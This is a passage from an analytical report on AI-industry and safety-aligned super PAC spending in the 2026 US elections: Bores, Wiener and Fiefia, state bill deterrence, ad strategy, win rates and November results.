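Fiefia was already running for the state Senate against Dan McCay, the Republican incumbent. Axios reported that he made AI super PACs and "tech oligarch" money an issue in his campaign, but it gave no figure for AI spending in his race. Deseret News (2026) counted more than $1.3 million from AI super PACs in Utah by early June, all in congressional primaries. Public First's Republican arm spent nearly $880,000 of that on Representative Celeste Maloy, and Think Big spent $450,000 on Ben McAdams, a former Democratic congressman.

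Fiefia won the June 23 primary comfortably. An early count in the Daily Herald, apparently covering only the Utah County part of the district, had him ahead 69% to 31%. Damon Cann, a political scientist at Utah State University, attributed the result to Fiefia's popularity in the part of the district he already represented, a desire for change, and anger at McCay over the redesign of the state flag (KUER, *Data center backlash helps sink Utah Senate President Stuart Adams in primary*, 2026). McCay told the Salt Lake Tribune (2026) that voters were upset about the price of gas, food and housing.

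Neither of them mentioned AI safety or AI money. Fiefia's win shows that a Republican could defy both the White House and the industry on AI and still be promoted by Republican voters, though his stance on AI may not be why they chose him. His race was also a weak test of super PAC attacks, since he may not have faced a large one.

Fiefia said afterward that "the chamber may change, but the issues and my focus won't". Still, his bill failed even though his career continued, and a legislator in another state who expects the same outcome might not spend a session on a similar bill.

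### Scott Wiener goes to Congress

Leading the Future is not known to have run a campaign against Wiener anywhere near as large as the one against Bores, although he would have been an obvious target. Fortune (2026) traces the AI companies' entry into election politics to his SB 1047, and he later passed SB 53. In 2026 he ran for the San Francisco seat that Nancy Pelosi was giving up.

Safety-aligned money, by contrast, supported Scott Wiener. A Public First super PAC spent $500,000 on his candidacy, according to Gazetteer SF. In October, Public First Action reportedly put another $3 million behind him, according to Punchbowl News, as cited in *AI-funded group backs Scott Wiener for Congress with stunning $3 million gift* (Zhou, 2026). Zhou noted that this could be more than his opponent's campaign had raised in total, excluding spending by outside groups.

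It isn't clear how the $3 million reached the race. Jobs and Democracy spent only about $2 million on all its candidates other than Bores and Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, who got roughly $1.6 million according to Axios. At least part of the Wiener money therefore probably went through another group, as Public First Action's money for Manny Rutinel did in Colorado.

Wiener advanced easily from the June primary, in which challengers criticized his position on Israel (Valdez, 2026, *Establishment Dems Stave Off the Left in Key California Congressional Primaries*). In November he defeated Connie Chan, a San Francisco supervisor whom Pelosi had endorsed (CBS News, *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi*).

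Campaign filings show at least $18 million in spending on Wiener's side and $5 million on Chan's (Zhou and Gilman, 2026, *Scott Wiener's experience, money, head start put Connie Chan in a hole*). The two sums from Public First were at most a fifth of Wiener's total. Without them, he would still have had far more money than Chan, along with the experience and early start that Zhou and Gilman also credit.

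As in Manhattan, the opponent made an issue of the help. Chan refused corporate PAC money, and her campaign accused Wiener of having "cozied up to Big AI". She also described herself as skeptical of AI and promised to limit the job losses it causes, so Leading the Future had little to gain by replacing Wiener with her. That may explain why it stayed out of the race, but it had as little to gain in New York and attacked Bores anyway. The network may have wanted to make an example of only one lawmaker, or the angry reaction in New York may have deterred it.

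The main cases look like this:

| State lawmaker | AI safety bill | AI super PAC money in the 2026 race | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Bores, New York | Lead Assembly sponsor of the RAISE Act | About $8 million against him, $13 million or more for him | Lost the primary by four points |
| Micah Lasher, New York | Co-sponsor of the RAISE Act | Not a target of Leading the Future | Won the primary and the seat |
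| Scott Wiener, California | Author of SB 1047 and SB 53 | About $3.5 million for him from Public First | Won the seat |
| Doug Fiefia, Utah | Sponsor of HB 286 | No amount reported | Won the primary |

These results give other legislators little reason to think that sponsoring a safety bill would end their careers. But three of the four were running for Congress, where both networks concentrated their money, and a state legislator running for reelection might not get the same protection. Wiener's success also came in San Francisco, and a sponsor from a closely divided district could not count on such friendly voters.

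At least at first, Wiener will have less control over AI policy in Congress than he had in Sacramento, where he could write a bill and steer it through the legislature himself. Pho (2026) notes in *Scott Wiener was the AI-safety world's congressional pick* that he will be a freshman, although he joins a Democratic majority that appears ready to regulate AI.

### Where the state money went

The AI money in state races, mostly from Meta and Google, went largely to Alabama, California, Florida, Georgia, Illinois, Ohio, South Dakota and Texas, according to Jenkins. Meta planned to support candidates friendly to AI in California, Illinois and Texas, among other states.

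Meta planned to spend $65 million on state races, almost half as much as Leading the Future's entire claimed fund, so it may be the more important donor for state legislators. It mainly rewarded candidates. If Meta can fill legislatures with people who don't want new AI rules, it doesn't need to frighten the members who do. Rewards can also influence sitting legislators, who may avoid a bill hoping for help later, but that effect would be even harder to detect than fear of an attack. The number of Meta's candidates who won would not reveal it, because a company can improve its record by supporting people who were going to win anyway.

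Leading the Future also preferred to reward state candidates rather than punish them. By August it had endorsed 18 legislative candidates, all Republicans, in eight states, including Utah, Florida and Texas. It put more money into two races for governor.

**Florida.** The network pledged $5 million to support Byron Donalds, a Republican congressman and the favorite to succeed Governor Ron DeSantis. Public First also ran ads for him, even though the two networks disagree about federal preemption of state AI laws. It did so because he appeared to oppose preemption, according to a Politico report that Jenkins cites.

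When the Associated Press called the race, Donalds had 50.1% of the vote to Democrat David Jolly's 48.7% (Cameron and Commander, 2026, *Byron Donalds beats David Jolly, becoming Florida's first Black governor*). The partial count was close enough that many things could have mattered, but AI money was a small part of the campaign. Donalds raised over $150 million more than Jolly (Payne, 2026, *Florida stays red*), so even the full $5 million would have been about 3% of that advantage.

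The Campaign Legal Center argues that a super PAC's help can determine whether a newly elected official supports a bill its donors oppose. Donalds's campaign doesn't fit that pattern so far. While Leading the Future was supporting him, he announced a federal bill to regulate data centers and signaled support for DeSantis's proposed AI bill of rights. Voters' anger about data centers seems to have influenced him more than the pledge did. His decisions as governor will be better evidence of the money's influence than his campaign positions.

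**Kansas.** Leading the Future spent $800,000 on Ty Masterson, the president of the state Senate. He won the Republican primary for governor in August and then narrowly lost to Cindy Holscher, a Democratic state senator who had promised to halt new data centers, according to an AP story in Salina Post's *Read Ty Masterson's statement after loss in race for Kansas governor* (2026). Masterson will still lead the Senate, where he has a great deal of power over which bills move forward, and Republicans control both chambers. The spending may still benefit Leading the Future if he remembers the help.

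### Did legislators back off in 2026?

A legislator who decides not to introduce a bill usually leaves no record of it, so evidence of deterrence has to come from bills that sponsors withdrew or weakened, or from lawmakers who explain why they changed course. No state lawmaker is known to have said that super PAC money made them drop or soften an AI bill. Few would want to admit it, so this is only weak evidence that the money deterred no one. But Republican legislators did complain about White House pressure, some anonymously, and they could have complained about the super PACs in the same way.

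Weaker bills are also unreliable evidence that the money deterred lawmakers, because AI safety bills such as SB 1047 were already losing their toughest provisions before the super PACs existed. The threat against Bores may have given Hochul more leverage in the final negotiations over the RAISE Act, but she also had to consider the companies' objections and Trump's new executive order.

The best-documented failures of AI bills in 2026 were in Republican states. They included HB 286 and Florida's AI bill of rights, which did not pass even though DeSantis had made it a priority. Pluribus News' *AI legislation falters as White House applies pressure* described the Florida bill's trouble. In April, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that White House officials had spoken to lawmakers in several Republican states to push for changes. One Republican legislator complained to Axios about "unelected bureaucrats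 weighing in on issues they shouldn't be".

This pattern fits federal pressure better than fear of the super PACs. The White House has strong influence over Republican legislators, who may need the president's goodwill in their next primary, but little over Democrats. Leading the Future had threatened a Democrat over a law in a Democratic state, so if its threat were the main cause, Democratic sponsors should have been among the first to back down.

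The December order's formal threats can't explain everything either. A lawsuit or a lost broadband grant would hurt the state as a whole, and only after a law had passed, but HB 286 stalled before then. Utah's leaders also let some AI bills go ahead. News From The States reported that narrower measures on chatbots and deepfakes advanced while HB 286 was stuck. The objection was apparently to rules for frontier developers, since legislators still felt free to regulate particular uses of AI.

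Campaign money and federal pressure may become harder to tell apart. If Innovation Council Action, which Sacks supports, uses its planned scorecard to choose targets, a legislator who receives a White House memo might reasonably expect attack ads to follow. The plan became public in April, after Utah's session ended, so it doesn't explain what happened to HB 286.

Candidates for higher office showed little fear of the industry. Tech Oversight Project's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 races for Congress and governor in which Democratic campaigns or their allies ran ads attacking the tech industry. It found only two Democratic ads mentioning Big Tech from 2020 to 2024. One of the new ads, in North Carolina, attacked Republican Laurie Buckhout for having an AI super PAC's support.

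Tech Oversight Project campaigns against the large tech companies and wanted to show that this message works. Its count also includes candidates for Congress and governor, most of whom talked about data centers, the cost of living and billionaires. A candidate can safely run such an ad without writing a bill on catastrophic risk. The ads are therefore good evidence that AI money did not stop candidates from criticizing the industry, but weaker evidence about whether it deterred lawmakers from sponsoring the kind of bill that Bores, Wiener and Fiefia did.

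The threat also faded after June. Sledge found that the AI super PACs cut back sharply after the primaries, and that the largest network spent modestly and mostly in safe seats. Legislators could take that as a sign that the risk was small, though the network still had tens of millions of dollars.

The 2026 sessions mostly show how legislators responded to the threat of an attack. The threat didn't stop Fiefia, who pursued HB 286 within months of Leading the Future's announcement that it would spend millions against Bores. Cann expects Utah legislators to introduce many data center bills now that voters have removed the Senate president over the issue. When most legislatures reconvene in early 2027, their members will for the first time choose bills knowing the full results, including Bores's defeat and Wiener's election.

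## How do the super PACs choose races and write their ads?

The AI super PACs prefer congressional seats that one party is almost certain to win. They support a candidate in that party's primary, or an incumbent who is likely to keep the seat anyway, and run ads about subjects the party's voters already care about, which rarely include AI. The campaign against Bores was unusual because it attacked a candidate and because some of its ads discussed AI policy.

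### Why safe seats with open primaries attract the money

In a district that leans heavily toward one party, the winner of that party's primary will almost certainly go to Congress. When the incumbent retires, several little-known candidates may run in the primary, and a few hundred thousand dollars of advertising can make one of them familiar to voters. The same sum would hardly matter in a close general election, when both parties and their allies advertise heavily. *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026) reports that crypto super PACs alone put $64 million into Ohio's 2026 Senate race.

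Texas had many such primaries because several members of Congress were retiring and Republicans had redrawn the districts. Chris Gober, a lawyer who had worked for Elon Musk's super PAC, ran for the seat of Michael McCaul, a retiring Republican. American Mission, Leading the Future's Republican arm, spent about $372,000 airing a single ad for him and about $747,000 in total through late February, according to The Texas Tribune. That was nearly half of all the advertising on his behalf, and he won the nomination. The crypto money spent in Ohio was about 85 times what American Mission spent on Gober.

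American Mission took less of a risk on Tom Sell, who was running for an open seat around Lubbock. It stayed out of the first round, where Sell won 40% of the vote, more than double any rival's share. It then spent about $579,000 on ads and text messages in the first weeks of the runoff. By waiting, the network avoided backing a loser, but it helped Sell when he needed it less.

After the Texas primaries, Leading the Future pledged $1.5 million to three Republicans running in reliably Republican districts in Georgia, Montana and Iowa. President Trump had already endorsed two of them, including Aaron Flint of Montana, though Fox News reported that outside money could prove decisive in these races. Flint won his primary by 30 points. His opponent, Al Olszewski, blamed $877,000 in super PAC ads and told the *Los Angeles Times*, "I got crushed" (Wieder, in *'I got crushed'*). The money may have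 widened the gap, but such a large win by a Trump-endorsed candidate is poor evidence that it decided the race.

The networks mostly avoid each other's races, as Wieder also found. This makes sense if they want to gain allies cheaply, because a contest like the one over Bores makes both sides spend more.

That contest also skews the national totals toward Democrats. White's pre-election count has AI super PACs spending $50.2 million to benefit Democrats and $28.8 million to benefit Republicans. Roughly $27 million of the Democratic sum was spent for or against Bores, since ads against him count as helping his Democratic rivals. Excluding that primary, the super PACs spent about $23 million to benefit Democrats, less than they spent to benefit Republicans.

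The super PACs rarely attacked candidates. By July, Leading the Future's network had spent about $8 million opposing Democrats and nothing opposing Republicans, according to Citation Needed. Nearly all of that must have gone against Bores. The Public First network had spent only $98,000 opposing anyone. An attack can warn other politicians, but a failed one makes an enemy of the target, while a candidate who gets help has no reason to be angry.

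### "Back the winners"

Molly White uses "back the winners" for a method she first described in the crypto industry's campaigns, in which a super PAC spreads fairly small sums across races that its candidates were going to win anyway. The purpose, according to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026), is to reward loyalty to the industry and raise the super PAC's win rate. Fairshake's list of House candidates for the autumn fit this method almost exactly. All 32 were incumbents, and all but four held safe seats (White, 2026, *Issue 111*). Fairshake did not help several reliable allies in close races.

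Donors benefit from this spending even though it doesn't change who wins. Ian Vandewalker of the Brennan Center told The Texas Tribune that candidates usually notice who is spending on their behalf. The donor can hope for a friendly hearing when the winner later votes on a bill. A long list of victories also makes the super PAC look powerful to politicians who don't check how many of the races were close. An industry that mainly wants to prevent new rules doesn't need a majority. In The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026), Matt Sledge suggested that the networks may want "a few friends in Congress" who can stop regulation.

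This method may gain donors less than they expect. Brian Roberts, a professor of government at the University of Texas at Austin, said the AI groups were supporting people who already agreed with them, "to elect kindred spirits". If he is right, the money doesn't change how those members vote. He also said that new members may have little influence, and that much depends on which party controls the House and which committees they join.

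Some of the AI networks' spending fits White's description well. Think Big spent more than $700,000 on Dan Koh in a Massachusetts primary in which he led by 15 to 20 points. But across crypto and AI together, White found that safe bets made up 61% of the contests and only 18% of the dollars. She counted a general election as competitive if the Cook Political Report, a forecaster, rated it a toss-up or leaning to one party, and a primary as competitive if the polls were close. The AI networks spent their biggest sums on primaries whose outcome was in doubt, above all the one in Manhattan.

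### Illinois and North Carolina

In the Illinois primaries of March 2026, Think Big backed two former members of Congress who wanted to return, Melissa Bean and Jesse Jackson Jr. Bean had spent more than a decade in banking since leaving the House. Jackson had resigned his seat in 2012 while under investigation and later received a 30-month prison sentence for misusing campaign funds (The American Prospect, 2026). Voters already know a former member's name, which normally makes advertising more effective, but many voters in Jackson's district also knew about his conviction.

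Think Big spent $2,568,457 in Illinois, including $1,430,036 on Jackson, according to Citation Needed. One digital ad purchase in February cost $555,568, the group told the FEC (2026). Bean won, but Jackson lost to Donna Miller, a Cook County commissioner. As of early July, Jackson was the only candidate supported by Leading the Future who had lost a primary, according to CNBC.

AI money was one of several outside forces in Jackson's race. Donors connected to AIPAC, the pro-Israel lobby, supported Miller, and a group called Affordable Chicago Now spent heavily on ads for her. Fairshake spent more than $800,000 against another candidate, state senator Robert Peters, who had supported rules for the crypto industry.

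Reports also conflict about whether the Public First side attacked Jackson. Fortune (2026) described AI-backed groups as opposing each other in the race and put the negative campaign against him at about $1 million. In *Money, money, money, money… Money*, the Illinois journalist Rich Miller (2026) attributed almost that much, plus $100,000 in support for Peters, to a super PAC funded by Anthropic. But Transformer's tracker shows no AI super PAC spending against Jackson, and Citation Needed's July totals show no spending by the Public First network against any Democrat. The money may have gone through a group that the trackers don't classify as an AI super PAC, as Public First Action's money did in Colorado. CNBC's count fits this explanation, since it lists Bores as the only losing candidate Public First had supported, although Peters lost too.

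Elsewhere in Illinois, La Shawn Ford, a state representative who had supported bills regulating AI and crypto, ran for an open House seat. Fairshake spent nearly $2.5 million against him, but he won the primary. Citation Needed shows no spending by Think Big in that race. Ford would have been a natural target if Leading the Future's network had wanted to punish every state legislator who supported AI rules. It seems to have singled out Bores, the leading sponsor of a law on the most advanced models.

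Public First's main early investment outside New York was in North Carolina, where Jobs and Democracy spent about $1.6 million on Representative Valerie Foushee, a Democrat defending a safe seat. *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026), a *Newsweek* article, wrongly places her in California and calls the groups supporting her "AI skeptic". That label is odd because the network's largest known donor develops some of the most capable AI models.

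Foushee won her primary narrowly, and the spending drew criticism, as Public First's help for Bores later did. The spending doesn't fit the "back the winners" model very well. Public First might have expected an easy win because she was an incumbent in a safe district, but $1.6 million is a lot to spend on a candidate who doesn't need help. The margin was small enough that the ads could have made the difference, but so could many other factors in the campaign.

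### What the ads talk about

Leading the Future paid for ads that took opposite positions on MAGA. Think Big's ad told Utah voters that they could trust Ben McAdams, a Democrat, because he "fought back against MAGA", while American Mission's ad in Texas called Gober a "MAGA warrior". In *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, written for the investigative news organization Bellingcat, Koltai (2026) studied more than 300 online video ad campaigns and found that the rival Public First network also praised or criticized Trump depending on whose votes it was trying to win.

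| Candidate | Network | What the ad emphasized |
|---|---|---|
| Chris Gober, Republican, Texas | Leading the Future | Support for Trump, and investing in technology to defeat China |
| Jessica Steinmann, Republican, Texas | Leading the Future | American innovation, law enforcement and the cost of living |
| Ben McAdams, Democrat, Utah | Leading the Future | Opposition to Trump's movement |
| Celeste Maloy, Republican, Utah | Public First | Trump's praise for her |
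| Carlos De La Cruz, Republican, Texas | Public First | Support for Trump |
| Colin Allred, Democrat, Texas | Public First | Opposition to Trump |

None of these ads mentions AI by name. The closest the industry's side comes is to mention "innovation" and China. The ads use health care and immigration in the same way as Trump. Wieder quotes an ad from one of the AI super PACs that praised Val Hoyle, an Oregon Democrat, for "standing up to big pharma", and Think Big attacked Bores for his work for a company that served ICE.

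Exceptions include Public First's ads for Bores, which promoted his AI safety law, and its ads for Byron Donalds in Florida, which cited his apparent opposition to federal preemption, according to the Arizona Capitol Times (2026). Both positions were popular with the voters each candidate needed.

However, the networks talk about AI when they explain why they support a candidate. Zac Moffatt of Leading the Future told Fox News that his group was helping candidates who understood "the need for a national regulatory framework on AI". Public First told Wieder that it supported Maloy because she had "worked the issue" of AI regulation and shown leadership among Republicans in Congress. Her opponent, Phil Lyman, suspected a more personal reason, because Public First co-founder Chris Stewart had held her seat before her. Both explanations could be true, since Stewart would know her views on AI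 better than most people.

The policy reason for some of Public First's other choices is less clear. Alex Mealer, a Republican in Houston who got about $234,000, told The Texas Tribune that she wanted clear, uniform national regulations and hoped to write Trump's AI framework into law. That framework urges Congress to override burdensome state laws. De La Cruz is a better fit, because he supports tighter controls on chip exports and better security at AI labs on his website. In many districts, a Republican who wants some safeguards may be the best candidate Public First can find, even if she is closer to Leading the Future on preemption.

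Voters are unlikely to learn any of this from the ads. Federal law requires a super PAC to identify itself in its ads, but names such as Jobs and Democracy or American Mission don't mention AI. Leading the Future also makes payments to Delaware companies, which makes it hard to find out who produces its ads. Those payments had reached $38.7 million by late October, according to figures Bot Mutiny took from The Intercept.

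### What voters think of AI

Polls give the industry's side a clear reason not to mention AI. Fortune (2026) described a March 2026 poll in which registered voters rated AI less favorably than ICE, which 56% viewed negatively and 38% positively. In a Marist University survey early that month, 85% of Americans expected AI-generated political content to spread misinformation about the midterms, according to FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*.

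Voters also express worry when pollsters ask more broadly about AI's risks. The AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* reports that 55% of voters in battleground Senate races were more concerned about AI's risks, while 19% were more excited about its potential growth. The institute campaigns for AI safeguards, and its question offered a choice between fear and excitement. Rouhandeh reports that more than 75% of the people CNN surveyed in September had fears and concerns about the growth of AI. People can worry about a technology and still find it useful, so these results don't mean that most voters reject AI altogether.

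Data centers are a more concrete problem for candidates. In the Gallup poll, 70% opposed building one in their own area. That figure reflects reluctance to live near a large facility as well as opposition to AI, since many people who accept power plants or landfills don't want to live next to one. But the poll question is close to the decision many communities faced in 2026, and a candidate whose supporters want more data centers has to defend that position to local voters.

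In the poll most directly about super PACs, Data for Progress questioned more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio. About three-quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate if they knew an AI super PAC had helped that candidate. Guardrails Alliance, which competes with Leading the Future, paid for the poll. The result probably overstates the damage in a real election, where most voters would not know about the money and few would abandon their party over one donor. Still, it suggests why a super PAC would avoid drawing attention to itself.

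Public First has the same reason to hide the source of its money, but less reason to avoid the subject of AI, because its position is popular and an ad calling for safeguards should win votes. Its ads probably leave AI out because voters care more about other things. AI ranked only 29th of 39 issues in the Blue Rose research, and Utah Republicans choosing between two conservatives probably learned more from Trump's opinion of Maloy than they would have from her views on frontier models. To gain an ally in Congress, a super PAC only needs its candidate to win, so its ads don't have to mention AI.

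The drawback for both networks is that when a candidate wins with ads about Trump or drug companies, neither she nor the super PAC that paid for them can claim that voters chose her AI policy.

### The retreat after the primaries

The two main networks had spent $50.7 million on the primaries but only $8.5 million on the general election by October 26. Leading the Future accounted for $7.4 million of the general election spending. Public First's super PACs spent the other $1.1 million, all of it in the previous few days. In July, when Leading the Future's main account held $31 million, Axios had thought the biggest spending might still be to come.

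Sledge compared FEC records with independent ratings of how close each race was and found that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. That is roughly $3 million of the about $59 million they had spent on candidates, including in primaries. As a share of general election spending alone, it would be about 35%.

Leading the Future's spending is consistent with that. Based on ratings from FiftyPlusOne, an election analytics site, 31% of the super PAC's general election money, or about $2.3 million, had gone to competitive races. All of that $2.3 million supported Darline Graham, the Republican senator from South Carolina. The rest of the general election money went to safe seats.

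The balance changed in the last days of the campaign. By election day, super PACs linked to Leading the Future had spent $4.8 million on Graham, nearly half of the roughly $10 million the network put into the general election (Stan 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Much of the increase came from Building the Future, the network's super PAC for supporters of data centers. The Intercept's count may have missed that money or been made before it was spent.

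Even this spending may have been a safe choice at first. South Carolina normally elects Republicans, and Graham had taken the seat of her late brother, Lindsey Graham, only in July. By October 28, a *New York Times*/Siena poll showed her tied at 48% with her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews.

Campaign finance observers told Sledge that the networks had pulled back because they realized how unpopular AI had become. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a watchdog group, said the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". Public First's spokesman, Anthony Rivera-Rodriguez, said Leading the Future's biggest backers were "walking away". The two groups are rivals, but those backers had added little since February. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

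Backlash probably explains part of the retreat, but the network's strategy also meant it would do less after the primaries. It chose safe seats because their primaries are cheap, which left it much less to do once those primaries were over. Leading the Future could have afforded to enter several more close races, since its last report before the election showed $34 million in hand, but it chose not to. Its help could also have given opponents a line of attack in those races, as it did in South Carolina, where Andrews called the senator "Data Center Darline" and a group supporting Democrats ran an ad saying that data centers were "bankrolling her campaign".

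## Did the spending change who won?

Darline Graham lost her Senate seat to Annie Andrews by 51.1% to 46.7%, even though Leading the Future's network had spent $4.8 million supporting her. Most of the other Republicans whom AI super PACs had helped in close races also lost. But Republicans lost close races all over the country, with or without AI money, and each of these results can be explained without it. AI money is more likely to have changed who won a few primaries, where voters can't choose by party and ads have more effect, but nobody has shown that it did.

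### What the $79 million covers

By the morning of election day, AI-focused super PACs had reported $79 million in independent expenditures on 68 House and Senate seats, according to White. Of the $50.2 million that benefited Democrats, $14.5 million was spent opposing their opponents. Almost all of the $28.8 million that benefited Republicans was spent supporting them directly. These totals include spending by both industry-backed and safety-aligned groups, so they aren't evidence that the AI industry prefers Democrats.

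The count leaves out state races and ads that nonprofits don't have to report. It can also omit money that passes through an outside group. In Colorado's 8th District, White lists You Can Push Back's support for Manny Rutinel in the primary but not the $2 million that Public First Action routed through Latino Victory Fund, the largest AI contribution to his nomination.

*The AI factions* (Gage 2026) gives a lower total of $72.3 million, taken from Transformer's tracker on November 6. Gage counts $27.9 million for the industry's side, while White counts $37.6 million for Leading the Future's network alone. The $9.7 million difference is close to the $8.15 million the network spent against Alex Bores plus the $1.6 million gap between published counts for Graham. Gage's figure may therefore leave out the attacks on Bores, although she doesn't say so. The groups opposing the industry outspent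 it by more than $16 million according to Gage's numbers, but the two sides were nearly even according to White's.

### Fairshake's 91%

After the election, a spokesman for the crypto super PAC Fairshake told an industry newsletter that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, or about 92%. White separated the races by how close they were:

| Fairshake's races in 2026 | Wins | Races | Win rate |
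|---|---|---|---|
| Its candidate was a clear or likely favorite | 74 | 74 | 100% |
| Competitive | 10 | 18 | 56% |
| All | 84 | 92 | 91% |

Fairshake's overall win rate mostly reflects how many safe seats it entered. If it had bought a few ads for the favorites in another 126 safe seats, and they had all won, its win rate would have risen to 96% without changing the outcome of any race.

Fairshake's record also looks worse when measured in dollars. About half of the $154.5 million it spent supported the losing side. It lost three of its four competitive general election races, including Ohio's Senate race, where Sherrod Brown won despite the $64 million crypto groups spent to defeat him. Crypto groups did better in competitive primaries and runoffs, where $30.8 million of the $48.5 million they spent went to the winning side.

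Even the 56% win rate doesn't measure the effect of the money. A super PAC could win most of its races by backing slight favorites who would have won anyway, or lose most of them and still have changed several results by helping candidates who were slightly behind. Measuring the effect requires an estimate of what would have happened without the money, which a win rate doesn't provide.

### The AI networks' primary records

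In July, CNBC reported that 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had supported had won their primaries. Jesse Jackson Jr. had lost and the other two hadn't had their primaries yet, so the network's candidates had won 25 of 26 completed primaries, or 96%. Public First's candidates had won 10 of 11, or 91%, and Bores was the only one who lost.

The two records look very different in dollar terms. Public First had spent about $20 million by then, including $13 million to $15 million (65% to 75%) supporting Bores, its one losing candidate. Leading the Future had spent more than $24 million, with only $1.4 million supporting Jackson. Its $8 million against Bores counts as a success because he lost.

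Leading the Future has a high win rate even though the AI and crypto industries "spent big and lost often" in the Illinois primaries in March, according to an Associated Press story in Fortune. Most of the money the two industries spent on losing campaigns there came from crypto, including more than $10 million against Juliana Stratton, who won the Democratic Senate primary by nearly eight points.

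White's exact calculation for Fairshake can't be repeated for the AI networks, because no published list separates each network's close primaries from its easy ones. *Election results*, a page of White's tracker, does give combined figures for crypto and AI: primary spending achieved its aim in 80 of 88 seats (91%), but only 72% of the $133.8 million was on the winning side. The super PACs lost more often where they spent more, as one would expect if they spent most of their money on uncertain races.

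### The November results

These are the main House and Senate races that drew AI money and were decided in November. Several of the sums went to primaries earlier in the year.

| Race | AI super PAC spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R), from Leading the Future's network | Lost, 46.7% to 51.1% |
| Nebraska, Senate | About $270,000 for Pete Ricketts (R), from Public First | Won, 50.3% to 43.7% |
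| Michigan, Senate | Just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (R), from Alliance for a Better Future | Lost to Abdul El-Sayed |
| Maine, Senate | $810,000 for Susan Collins (R), from Alliance for a Better Future | Lost to Troy Jackson |
| Colorado 8th | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R), from Public First, besides the primary money for Manny Rutinel (D) | Rutinel won |
| North Carolina 1st | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R), from Leading the Future, and $612,000 against her, from Guardrails Alliance | Lost, 46.8% to 50.1% |
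| Alabama 2nd | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R), from Public First | Lost to Shomari Figures |
| Florida 25th | $857,000 for Scott Singer (R), from Public First, and $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D), from Leading the Future | Moskowitz won, 51.5% to 46.4% |
| Montana 1st | $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R), from Leading the Future | Lost, 45.7% to 51.5% |
| Texas 35th | $1.49 million for Carlos De La Cruz (R), from Public First | Lost |

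The vote shares are provisional figures from *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026), published the morning after the election.

Published figures for spending on Graham range from $3.2 million to $4.8 million. The highest, which Sataua took from White's tracker, is the most complete because it covers both American Mission and the network's data center super PAC, Building the Future. Building the Future spent $2.51 million of that total. The lower figures look like earlier or partial counts of the same ads. Rouhandeh reported $4.5 million on October 30, with several days of advertising still to come. White wrote that AI groups had spent nearly $4.1 million on Graham, but her tracker showed $4.8 million that day, so she had probably used an older number. Gage's $3.2 million comes from Transformer's tracker, which may not have had all of Building the Future's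 reports yet.

Four of the races White was following were too close to call on November 4. Guardrails Alliance had spent against Flint in Montana, Republican Jay Feely in Arizona's 1st District, and Democratic congressman Jimmy Gomez in Los Angeles, and all three lost. Bill Huizenga, a Republican whom Fairshake supported, lost the fourth race, in Michigan's 4th District.

Leading the Future's November record depends on what counts as entering a competitive race. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, counts only Graham's South Carolina race, which makes the record 0 for 1. Gage adds Flint and Buckhout and says the network lost all three of its competitive races. But the network had supported Buckhout in her primary, which she won. Sledge found that by late October the network had put money into only one competitive general election, Graham's, so its money for Flint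 probably went to his primary too. If Flint's race counts, Moskowitz's should too, because Flint lost by almost six points and Moskowitz won by five. That would make the record 1 for 4.

Public First's results differed by party. Gage lists four Democrats who won: Rutinel, Scott Wiener in California, Brian Poindexter in Ohio and Bob Brooks in Pennsylvania. Of the five Republicans she names, only Ricketts won. De La Cruz, Marques, Singer and Alex Mealer lost.

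Public First spent about $3.5 million on those four Republicans. Together with Bores, they accounted for between 63% and 70% of the $26.4 million its party arms spent over the cycle. Leading the Future spent about $7.3 million, a fifth of its total, backing candidates known to have lost, including Jackson. By this measure the industry's network had the better record, contrary to most headlines, but almost all of its advantage came from the Bores race in Manhattan. Without that race, known losers accounted for about a quarter of Leading the Future's spending and a little more than a quarter of Public First's.

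### What the networks made of it

Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", according to Stan. Leading the Future did lose the one close general election race on which it spent heavily. But the Republicans Public First backed did about as badly, and Public First had spent too little on the general election to claim much credit for a national result. Brad Carson said "We showed our might", but his network's November results were less impressive than the size of its budget.

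Leading the Future didn't claim to have changed any results. It told Politico that it was committed to "a multi-cycle effort" and that 2028 would show who really cared, according to Gage. It finished with more than $20 million, so it can afford to try again. The group had just lost its largest race, which gave it an obvious reason to point to the next election, but its answer also fits a strategy of gaining allies in safe seats.

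Two newer groups have the most impressive record. All six candidates that Tomorrow Together opposed lost, and so did all five that Guardrails Alliance opposed in the general election. Gage describes this as "11 for 11", but both groups opposed Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, so the 11 losses involve 10 people. Nine of them were Republicans in a very bad year for Republicans, and Gage herself warns that this makes the effect of the money hard to separate from the national result. The tenth, Gomez, was a Democrat who lost in Los Angeles. A swing toward Democrats can't explain that loss, but one race is too little to show that Guardrails Alliance caused it.

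### A national swing

In an interview with Michigan Public before the Manhattan primary, White called the spending "a real experiment" in whether such money could sway races. The effect of the spending is hard to isolate because the networks chose which candidates to help rather than picking them at random, and the whole country then moved toward one party.

*What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) cites an Associated Press count of at least seven Republican Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts that had flipped by the next morning. Gage, writing two days later, cites more than 40 House seats. Hashim thought Democrats might end up with 56 senators and as many as 261 House members, and called the result by some measures their best since Watergate. Democrats also won a Senate seat in Mississippi, their first there in 44 years, after spending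 almost nothing on the race, according to Fortune.

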